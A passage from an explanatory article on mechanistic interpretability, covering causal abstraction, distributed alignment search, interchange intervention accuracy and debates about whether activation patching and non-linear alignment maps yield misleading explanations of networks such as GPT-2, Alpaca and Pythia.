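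With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for *B*₁ alone, but we don't have to try them all because the second hidden layer depends only on the sums *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄. Each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, which leaves four cases. The output *y* is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ, so the network agrees with the circuit after every interchange intervention.

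The match holds only for states that the network reaches on its own. Suppose an experimenter sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1, which no input does, while the second pair matches. Then *y* is 0.02, which means "no", but someone who carelessly took *B*₁ to be 1 because the two numbers are equal would predict "yes". Constructive abstraction therefore limits interventions to values that occur on actual inputs.

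### Recoding the state first

Networks that learn by gradient descent have no particular reason to keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a toy example of what goes wrong. A network receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

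*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*, *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. These two neurons hold *p* and *q* exactly, but turned through an angle of 20 degrees.

Suppose the base input has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, which gives neuron activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input has both variables at 1, which gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying *p* from the source should change the answer to "true". If we treat *h*₁ as the neuron for *p* and copy its activation, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". If we instead rotate both activation vectors back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the source to the base, and rotate the result forward again, we get (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the network answers "true", because *p* is represented along a direction that mixes the two neurons.

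We call a reversible recoding like this a translation. *H* is an abstraction under translation of *L* if we can translate *L* and then find *H* by grouping the new variables.

The definition allows any one-to-one recoding, including ones more drastic than a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. It computes *D*₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and *D*₂, which is the final answer computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies *D*₂, so *D*₁ affects nothing, just as *n* affects nothing in Network B. We can still turn the second circuit into the original one by defining *B*₁ as *D*₁, and *B*₂ as 1 when *D*₁ = *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. But to "set *B*₁ to 1" in the second circuit, we have to fix *D*₁ at 1 and also rewire *D*₂ so that it depends only on *A*₃ and *A*₄.

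Many people would deny that the second circuit solves the task by comparing two comparisons, so the choice of permitted recodings matters a lot. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a proof that if every recoding is permitted, nearly any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it.

### Distributed alignment search

In practice, researchers propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Early searches tried one group of neurons after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, looks for a rotation instead, and finds it by gradient descent. To look for *B*₁ and *B*₂ in a trained network, a researcher would:

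1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions, *k*, each variable gets.
2. Start with a random rotation *Q*, which turns an activation *h* into *z* = *Qh*. The first *k* numbers in *z* will stand for *B*₁ and the next *k* for *B*₂. Any others form a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity irrelevant to the task.
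3. Draw a base and a source input, copy *B*₁ from source to base in the simple model, and record its answer as the target.
4. Run the network on both inputs, replace the first *k* numbers of the base's *z* with the source's, rotate back with *Q*⁻¹ and let the later layers finish.
5. Adjust *Q* slightly to make the target answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights as they are.
6. Repeat with many pairs, and do the same for *B*₂ and for both variables at once, taking each from its own source.

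The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interventions after which the two models give the same answer) / (all interventions tested).

An alignment can score well above zero even if the subspace it picks has no effect on the network's answer. Copying a state into that subspace leaves the answer unchanged, which is what the simple model predicts whenever the base and source inputs agree on the variable. For *B*₁ in the binary task, they agree half the time, so an irrelevant subspace scores 50%.

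Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the task, representing each object as a random list of numbers, until the networks had perfect accuracy even on objects that were not in the training data. They then compared three hypotheses about the first hidden layer. The baselines were a brute-force search through groups of adjacent neurons and the assignment of whole neurons closest to the rotation DAS had learned.

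| Variables in the simple model | Brute-force search | Closest whole neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The variables were in the network, but they were spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so no grouping the researchers tried came close to isolating them. The brute-force search was not exhaustive, since it covered only adjacent neurons and the closest assignment of whole neurons did better on the full hypothesis. Even so, the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large.

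The perfect score came from a network with 16 neurons per layer when each variable had eight dimensions, so the two variables together took up the whole layer. The score was 0.88 with one dimension per variable and 0.97 with two. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the same interventions used to fit the rotation. Training the alignment to produce an effect can inflate the score, so a stricter test would use new interventions, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does.

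DAS would miss the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, because the colour is encoded as a product and no rotation turns a product into a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable encoded non-linearly.

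### A language model that checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early open chat model with seven billion parameters. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a given price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. To avoid trying every possible *k*, they used a version of DAS that learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation.

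All four simple models tested solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish between them. The baseline is the approximate score obtained with a random rotation.

| Variables in the simple model | Baseline | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.50 | 0.86 |
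| The midpoint of the range | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range itself | 0.60 | 0.72 |

For example, suppose the base gives a range of 2 to 6 dollars and a price of 1 dollar, while the source gives a range of 3 to 8 dollars and a price of 9 dollars. The answer to both is "no". But the source's price is above its lower limit. If we copy that fact into the base, the simple model with two checks predicts "yes", because the base's price is also below its upper limit.

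The two causal models that check limits beat their baselines by 36 and 40 points, and the other two beat theirs by 10 and 12. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because an intervention sometimes puts Alpaca in a better state than it reached by itself. The figures are again the best of three runs, and also the best over many layers and token positions, which inflates the scores of all four causal models. But at one of the best-scoring locations for the causal model with two checks, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the score from 0.83 to 0.53.

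The transfer tests are more convincing than the headline scores. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then used it unchanged with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 for the old range and 0.95 for the new one. For the causal model with two checks, the best IIA was still 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" and "False", the alignment broke down only near the top of the network at the final token, where Alpaca was presumably turning its result into a particular word. A subspace that merely pushed the output towards the word "Yes" should not have carried over to "True".

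### The claim that a high score supports

For a given layer, subspace and set of inputs, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports the claim that the subspace plays the causal role of the variable, meaning that replacing the subspace's value with its value from another run changes the network's answer in the same way that the matching replacement changes the simple model's answer. This claim about use is stronger than any that patching a single pair of sentences can support, because it covers many combinations of base and source inputs and predicts a specific answer for each.

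If the score is below 100%, the abstraction is only approximate. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of approximate abstraction, in which a researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the similarities. IIA scores each result 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, then takes the average. Other researchers have used the largest mismatch instead of the average, which is a stricter standard. An IIA of 95% could mean that mismatches occur at random or that the simple model is always wrong about some kind of input that makes up 5% of the test, and the difference matters to someone relying on the explanation for safety.

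IIA also compares only the final answers, whereas exact transformation compares every variable. To map the variables in between, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stipulate that whatever state the network reaches on an input counts as the value the simple model computes for that input. The label "the first pair matches" therefore comes from the simple model and doesn't show that the network's state has that content.

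Even a perfect score can leave open which variable the state holds. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", because taxis are cars. Negation reverses the direction. For example, people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The simple model had one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. At layer 9, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00.

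They then tried to split the entailment subspace into one part for each word, using a second rotation. Exchanging the part for a single word gave an IIA of up to 0.98. The state apparently held both "taxi" and "car", and later layers worked out the relation between them. Copying both words also copies their relation, so the original test could not show whether the state held the relation or only the words. The same problem arises in the hand-built network, where copying *x*₁ and *x*₂ from the source passes every test for *B*₁, although these are just the raw inputs. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried to split the "first pair matches" subspace of the trained equality networks, they got 0.51, which is chance, so those networks do seem to have computed the relation and dropped the objects.

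A high score does not single out one algorithm. The model of Alpaca that checks only the lower limit and the one that checks both limits can both be correct, since the first leaves the check of the upper limit to the final step. Wu and colleagues therefore say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is weaker evidence, because the variable may have a non-linear code, the search may have got stuck, or the network may use an algorithm that nobody has proposed.

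### Erasure, patching and steering as special cases

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that most experiments on a network's internals test some causal abstraction, usually with a very small simple model. The methods differ in which variables the simple model contains and which interventions count as setting them.

| Method | Simple model | Matching intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Input and an on/off switch determine the output | Erasing the property turns the switch on |
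| Patching | Input determines a state, which determines the output | Copying the state from another run sets it to that run's value |
| Steering | Input and a controlled variable determine the output | Adding the vector sets the variable |

For erasure, the simple model has a switch for whether a property has been erased, but no variable for the property itself. It behaves like the network when the switch is off and makes certain predicted errors when the switch is on. For example, Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT. The matching simple model could have a variable for "part of speech erased" but not for "noun" or "verb". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write that such studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept and do not describe how it does so.

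In its simplest form, patching tests whether a state carries the whole effect of changing one input into another. An entire layer passes this test in any network. The test becomes informative when the state is small, or when the simple model has several variables that an experimenter can set separately, such as *B*₁ and *B*₂.

Steering fits the framework only if the map ω includes vector addition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that steering may act on an activation that has the same value for every input, like the number *k* in the previous section, in which case an interchange intervention on it would do nothing. They conclude that uncovering how a network reasons requires interchange interventions, though an analysis without them may still uncover how to control that reasoning.

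### "No computation without abstraction"

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements a computational model only if that model is an abstraction under translation of the system. They call this necessary condition "no computation without abstraction", after Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". On this view, even a network that answers every "same or different" problem correctly implements the circuit with *B*₁ and *B*₂ only if some set of interventions on the network mirrors the interventions on *B*₁ and *B*₂.

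The condition includes no requirement about meaning, so someone who thinks that real computation also requires the right representations can accept it and add that requirement. The condition also sets no limit on the recodings, so the circuit with the idle *D*₁ satisfies it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest choosing among recodings by asking what the explanation is for. If we only want to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, a complicated recoding may be enough. Usually we also want to predict what will happen on new inputs. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the circuit. We should then expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too, provided that the child can tell "up" from "down", because the arrows only need to replace the faces as *A*₃ and *A*₄. Finding a state that plays the role of *B*₂ under some contrived recoding gives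 no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that simple recodings such as rotations are more likely to pick out states that function as units in the network. They cite a 2025 study in which variables located by linear recodings helped predict how language models would behave on new versions of a task, such as a price check in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

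## When the intervention itself produces the effect

In the steering example, adding to the number *k* changes the verb, but patching *k* does nothing because *k* is 0 in every run. Copying real values here avoids an effect that the network never produces by itself. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can still produce such effects when a researcher copies the position along a direction that mixes several neurons, as DAS does.

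### Switching on a dormant coordinate

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* from its input to its output. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

*y* = 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*.

The first coordinate is "causally disconnected", meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is "dormant", meaning it is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output. In normal runs, only the third coordinate carries *x* to the output.

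Suppose a researcher patches along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v* = (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

| What the researcher copies | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
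| Position along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying either of the first two coordinates alone has no effect on the output. The runs differ along the mixed direction only because their first coordinates differ, but patching that direction adds half of this difference to the second coordinate. The second coordinate's output weight of 2 then doubles that half, so the output equals the source input for every pair of inputs. This direction would therefore have an IIA of 100%, the same as the third coordinate.

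### A case in GPT-2

When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every part of the network adds its output.

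Layer 8 also contains an MLP, which processes each token's list separately. The earlier researchers had found that it contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the MLP's hidden neurons that carried the order of the names. They also looked for one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much this lowered the logit difference. The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one, so a drop of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

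| What the researchers copied | Drop, MLP (%) | Drop, residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |
| Position along the learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state don't affect anything later. The learned direction depended heavily on those dimensions, as the toy direction depends on the first coordinate. Copying the MLP's whole state slightly increased GPT-2's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant later heads made little difference.

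The test used new names, objects, places and templates, so the MLP result was not due to memorised sentences. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights. They added the change that each patch made in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found lowered the logit difference more than the original direction had. Random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so a layer that receives the signal and whose output reaches later heads seems to be enough to produce the effect.

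### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue mainly that removing a direction's disconnected part can make a good direction fail.

In the toy network, the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), is supposed to be the genuine direction. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second piece moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

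This calculation leaves the second piece shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the loss. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 then gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, which is incorrect here. Even with rescaling, the test cannot distinguish this direction from (1, 1, 0)/√2 in a network with only one output, because both leave exactly the same remainder and so both pass. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions can leave different remainders.

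Both sides recognise a deeper ambiguity in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues show that in suitably rotated coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the coordinate that carries *x*, while the old third coordinate becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The network's behaviour does not favour either description. However, they argue that real networks have meaningful boundaries, because attention heads and MLPs do different jobs, and that the rotation needed to make their GPT-2 direction look genuine would have to mix the two.

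Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without visible effect, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and that of the wrong name rises by the same amount. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1, a sizeable change for one component, especially as four heads normally produce the signal.

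Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed its answers about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the network return the source's answer, so it gives little evidence about how the network stores facts.

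If researchers established such effects, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is fair if the question is what a network *can* do. But anyone who claims that GPT-2 uses this MLP to track the names in ordinary runs has to explain why copying its whole state doesn't help and random weights work just as well. One possible answer is that the MLP carries the signal in two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out for any single layer, but they find it implausible in general because the same reasoning would apply to almost every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate.

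### States that the network never reaches

The patched state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution because the second coordinate is 0 for every input. But copying only the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), which is also off-distribution. An off-distribution state therefore does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

Unnatural states are also hard to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The paper also found measurable differences from natural states with three common methods: shifting states by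 the difference between two averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues had used on Alpaca.

An off-distribution state is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it, but it can cause problems if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one worked example, a network adds up three ReLU units and outputs "A" if the sum is positive and "B" otherwise. Adding the difference between the two class averages to one of the B states changes the output to "A", as intended. But the whole effect comes through the third unit, which is 0 for every natural state of either class.

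Hidden pathways can also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. In an extended version of this network, the same altered state produces "A" in some contexts. In others, it produces a third answer, "C", which no natural state would produce there. Finding every such context would require testing them all, which is not feasible.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the patch is used to support. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) both differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in ways that the output weights cancel out. Both patches are therefore good evidence that the output depends on this layer's information about *x*. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the first patch that the second coordinate carries *x* in normal runs.

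A partial remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that keeps each patched state close to the average of natural states with the same variable values. On Alpaca's price-checking task, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. This makes it less likely that Alpaca's high scores came from strange internal states, although a state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

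### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, copying only the position along the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the whole state lowered it by 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how copying part of the state can have a larger effect than copying all of it.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let *w* be the gradient, which lists how quickly the output changes as each number in the state changes. Their analysis is "to first order", which means that it treats the output as changing in proportion to the state. Copying the whole state then changes the output by *w*·Δ. Copying only the position along a direction *d* adds (*d*·Δ)*d* to the state, so its effect is

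*e*(*d*) = (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).

If we split the whole space into directions at right angles to one another, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole:

*e*(*d*₁) + *e*(*d*₂) + … = *w*·Δ.

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the effects of the others add up to less than zero. In the toy network, where the formula is exact, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and *w* = (0, 2, 1):

| Direction | Effect on the output |
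|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 2 to the dormant coordinate, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 2. Copying the whole state does both, which leaves the dormant coordinate at 0, as in every normal run. The negative effect therefore does not come from a separate mechanism that opposes the first.

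Other directions have even larger effects. The maximum is halfway between *w* and Δ, and if the angle between them is *θ*, it equals

½(1 + 1/cos *θ*)

times the effect of the whole state. In the toy network, this is about 2.1 times. Patching along that direction would move the output from 1 to about 9.3, even though the source input gives only 5.

### Changing only the training objective

Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. Training can therefore favour directions that make this answer more probable than the source input itself makes it.

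CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how far their interventions shift the odds between two answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the median ratio of DAS's score to whole-state patching's was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every published model size. The released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed the code and retrained DAS, it still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19. CausalGym also reports scores that subtract the result on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the median task at only two of nine model sizes.

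To isolate the role of the objective, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the source's output exactly. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

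They then trained DAS again from the same starting directions, but with a loss that penalised effects either smaller or larger than the source's. The median distance from the source's effect was now only 3.0%. This is expected, since DAS was trained to match that effect, and it doesn't show that the new direction is the right one. But the model, layer and training examples were the same both times, so the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the researcher's choice of objective.

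Another possible explanation is that whole-state patching understates the effect of the property. CausalGym's pairs often change more than one thing, as when "senators" replaces "minister", and changing the noun could offset the effect of changing its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with pairs that differed only in number. DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of model and task.

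In six small models, DAS also had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. The difference was usually modest, with a median at those places of 0.14 times the total effect of changing the input.

In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole layer 10 state for "cherished" between this review and a negative one, in either direction, produced 0.09 of the total effect, while patching only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) produced 0.86. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the DAS patch with all later attention held at its values from the base run, and the effect fell to 0.09. The learned direction had worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to the patched word. Across all the places they measured, holding attention fixed removed 58%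 of DAS's total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

### Controls for a claim of use

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect *e*:

1. Measure *G*\*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other place in the layer. Use whichever gives the larger effect, and report the uncertainty.
2. Report *e*/*G*\*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as further evidence about that place.
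3. If *e* is clearly above zero but *G*\* is not, do not conclude that the network uses that place.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction carries the right variable. Copying an entire layer gives a ratio of 1 in any network, and a ratio above 1 doesn't rule a direction out. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, but they have independent evidence that the network uses it. The heads known to produce the signal contribute to that direction, and its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the later heads is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

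*G*\* can also miss a real use. For example, a state may matter only in combination with states at two or more other places, but *G*\* includes at most one other place.

A researcher who claims that a network uses a direction to carry some property in ordinary runs should therefore also check that:

- in runs without any intervention, the part of the direction that affects later layers varies with the property;
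- the effect holds for new examples, templates and contexts;
- the same search in a layer with random weights finds nothing comparable;
- the patched states stay close to natural ones and do not activate units that are normally silent;
- the parts of the network that produce and use the property, where researchers know them, act along that direction.

GPT-2's MLP direction passes the test on new templates but fails the comparison with random weights. Without any intervention, the order of the names shows up much more clearly in the disconnected part of that direction than in the part that affects the output. The residual-stream direction also passes the test on new templates, and the order of the names is clear both along that direction and along the direction that most affects the later heads.

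## Whether causal abstraction can be satisfied too easily

Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm only if its states can be recoded so that interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. If researchers may choose any recoding, they might always find one that works. Philosophers raised the same worry about computation long before researchers began patching language models.

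### Rocks that run programs

On a simple account of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this account makes computation trivial, because almost any physical system would then run almost any program. Suppose a program for a traffic light goes from red to green to amber, and a rock lying in the sun goes from cool to warm to hot. If we let "cool" stand for red, "warm" for green and "hot" for amber, the rock goes through the program's states in order.

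David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the match must also respect causal structure. In his account, each component of a computational state corresponds to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. If the traffic-light program has a pedestrian button, for example, some part of the rock must correspond to the button, and changing that part must change which state comes next.

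Causal abstraction requires every intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network with a matching effect. But Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret a 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument that also applies to causal accounts.

### A perfect match for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps that can recode each layer's state in any reversible way. They proved that, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map of this kind gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The proof needs five assumptions:

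1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
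5. The network does the task correctly.

The circuit for the "same or different" task, with variables *B*₁ (the first pair matches) and *B*₂ (the second pair matches), illustrates the proof. We can number the inputs by reading their four digits as a binary number, so 1, 0, 0, 0 is input 8 and 1, 1, 0, 1 is input 13. The network's states for these inputs differ, so a map can recode one as (8, 8, 8) and the other as (13, 13, 13). The first number stands for *B*₁, the second stands for *B*₂, and the third is unused. Each number identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable we choose.

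We copy *B*₁ from input 13 into a run on input 8, which gives (13, 8, 8). Ordinary runs always give three equal numbers, so no input produces this combination, and we can let it stand for any state of the layer that the map has not used. Input 13 begins with a matching pair and input 8 ends with one, so the circuit outputs "yes". We therefore choose a state from which the later layers produce "yes". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. If we do the same for every other combination, the network's output will match the circuit's after every intervention.

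This construction does not require the network to work out whether a pair matches. Whoever builds the map works out the right answers in advance and stores them in the map, and the later layers only need to be able to produce both answers. Keeping patched states close to natural ones helps against hidden pathways, but it would not prevent the map from storing the answers. The map could assign (13, 8, 8) a state extremely close to the natural one for 1, 1, 0, 0, where the network already answers "yes".

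Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of "extreme overfitting". Their theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network in place of the usual rotation. They measured IIA on interventions they had not used to train the map.

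The first experiments used small networks trained on the "same or different" task. With linear maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer there. But IIA was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

The other main experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The 31M and 70M models cannot do the task even after full training. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before training.

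These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are possible because IIA measures only the accuracy of answers given after an intervention. The map learns from a million interventions which states make the model produce the target name, whether or not the model would reach those states without intervention. An IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect that the map is supplying the answers.

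The 410M model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, whereas the IIA of linear maps rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

The non-linear maps did not succeed with every algorithm. One algorithm for the "same or different" task stores the first object itself, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their map was too small. When they trained it on 1,000 examples, its IIA on those examples was above 99%, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, its IIA did not exceed 55% even on the training examples. Some of the maps that the theorem guarantees may therefore be too complicated to learn in practice.

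### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in ordinary DAS. The theorem does not cover linear maps, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments provides good evidence that they are more discriminating.

In this experiment, a network receives three pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. A rival algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in their second layer and others to hold the rival's there, so they knew which algorithm each network had learned.

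In that layer, linear maps gave perfect IIA for the algorithm the network had learned and about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other algorithm. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished, and both algorithms appeared to fit.

Restricting the maps to linear ones is harder to justify in general. Networks can encode variables non-linearly, as Othello-GPT does with the colour of a disc, and a linear map would miss them. A researcher who allows only linear maps also cannot use the results to show that networks encode information linearly, since the method could not have found any other encoding. Sutter and colleagues feel that the Pythia results favour linear encoding, but admit that they cannot formalise this intuition. They call the choice between missing non-linear variables and making the test trivial the "non-linear representation dilemma". Without an independent reason to expect a linear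 code, they recommend examining how IIA increases with the map's complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In some of the Pythia experiments, they had a higher IIA than the model's ordinary accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Makelov and colleagues also used a linear search to find the direction in a layer with random weights.

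### Several explanations of one network

Even without recoding, one network can match several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

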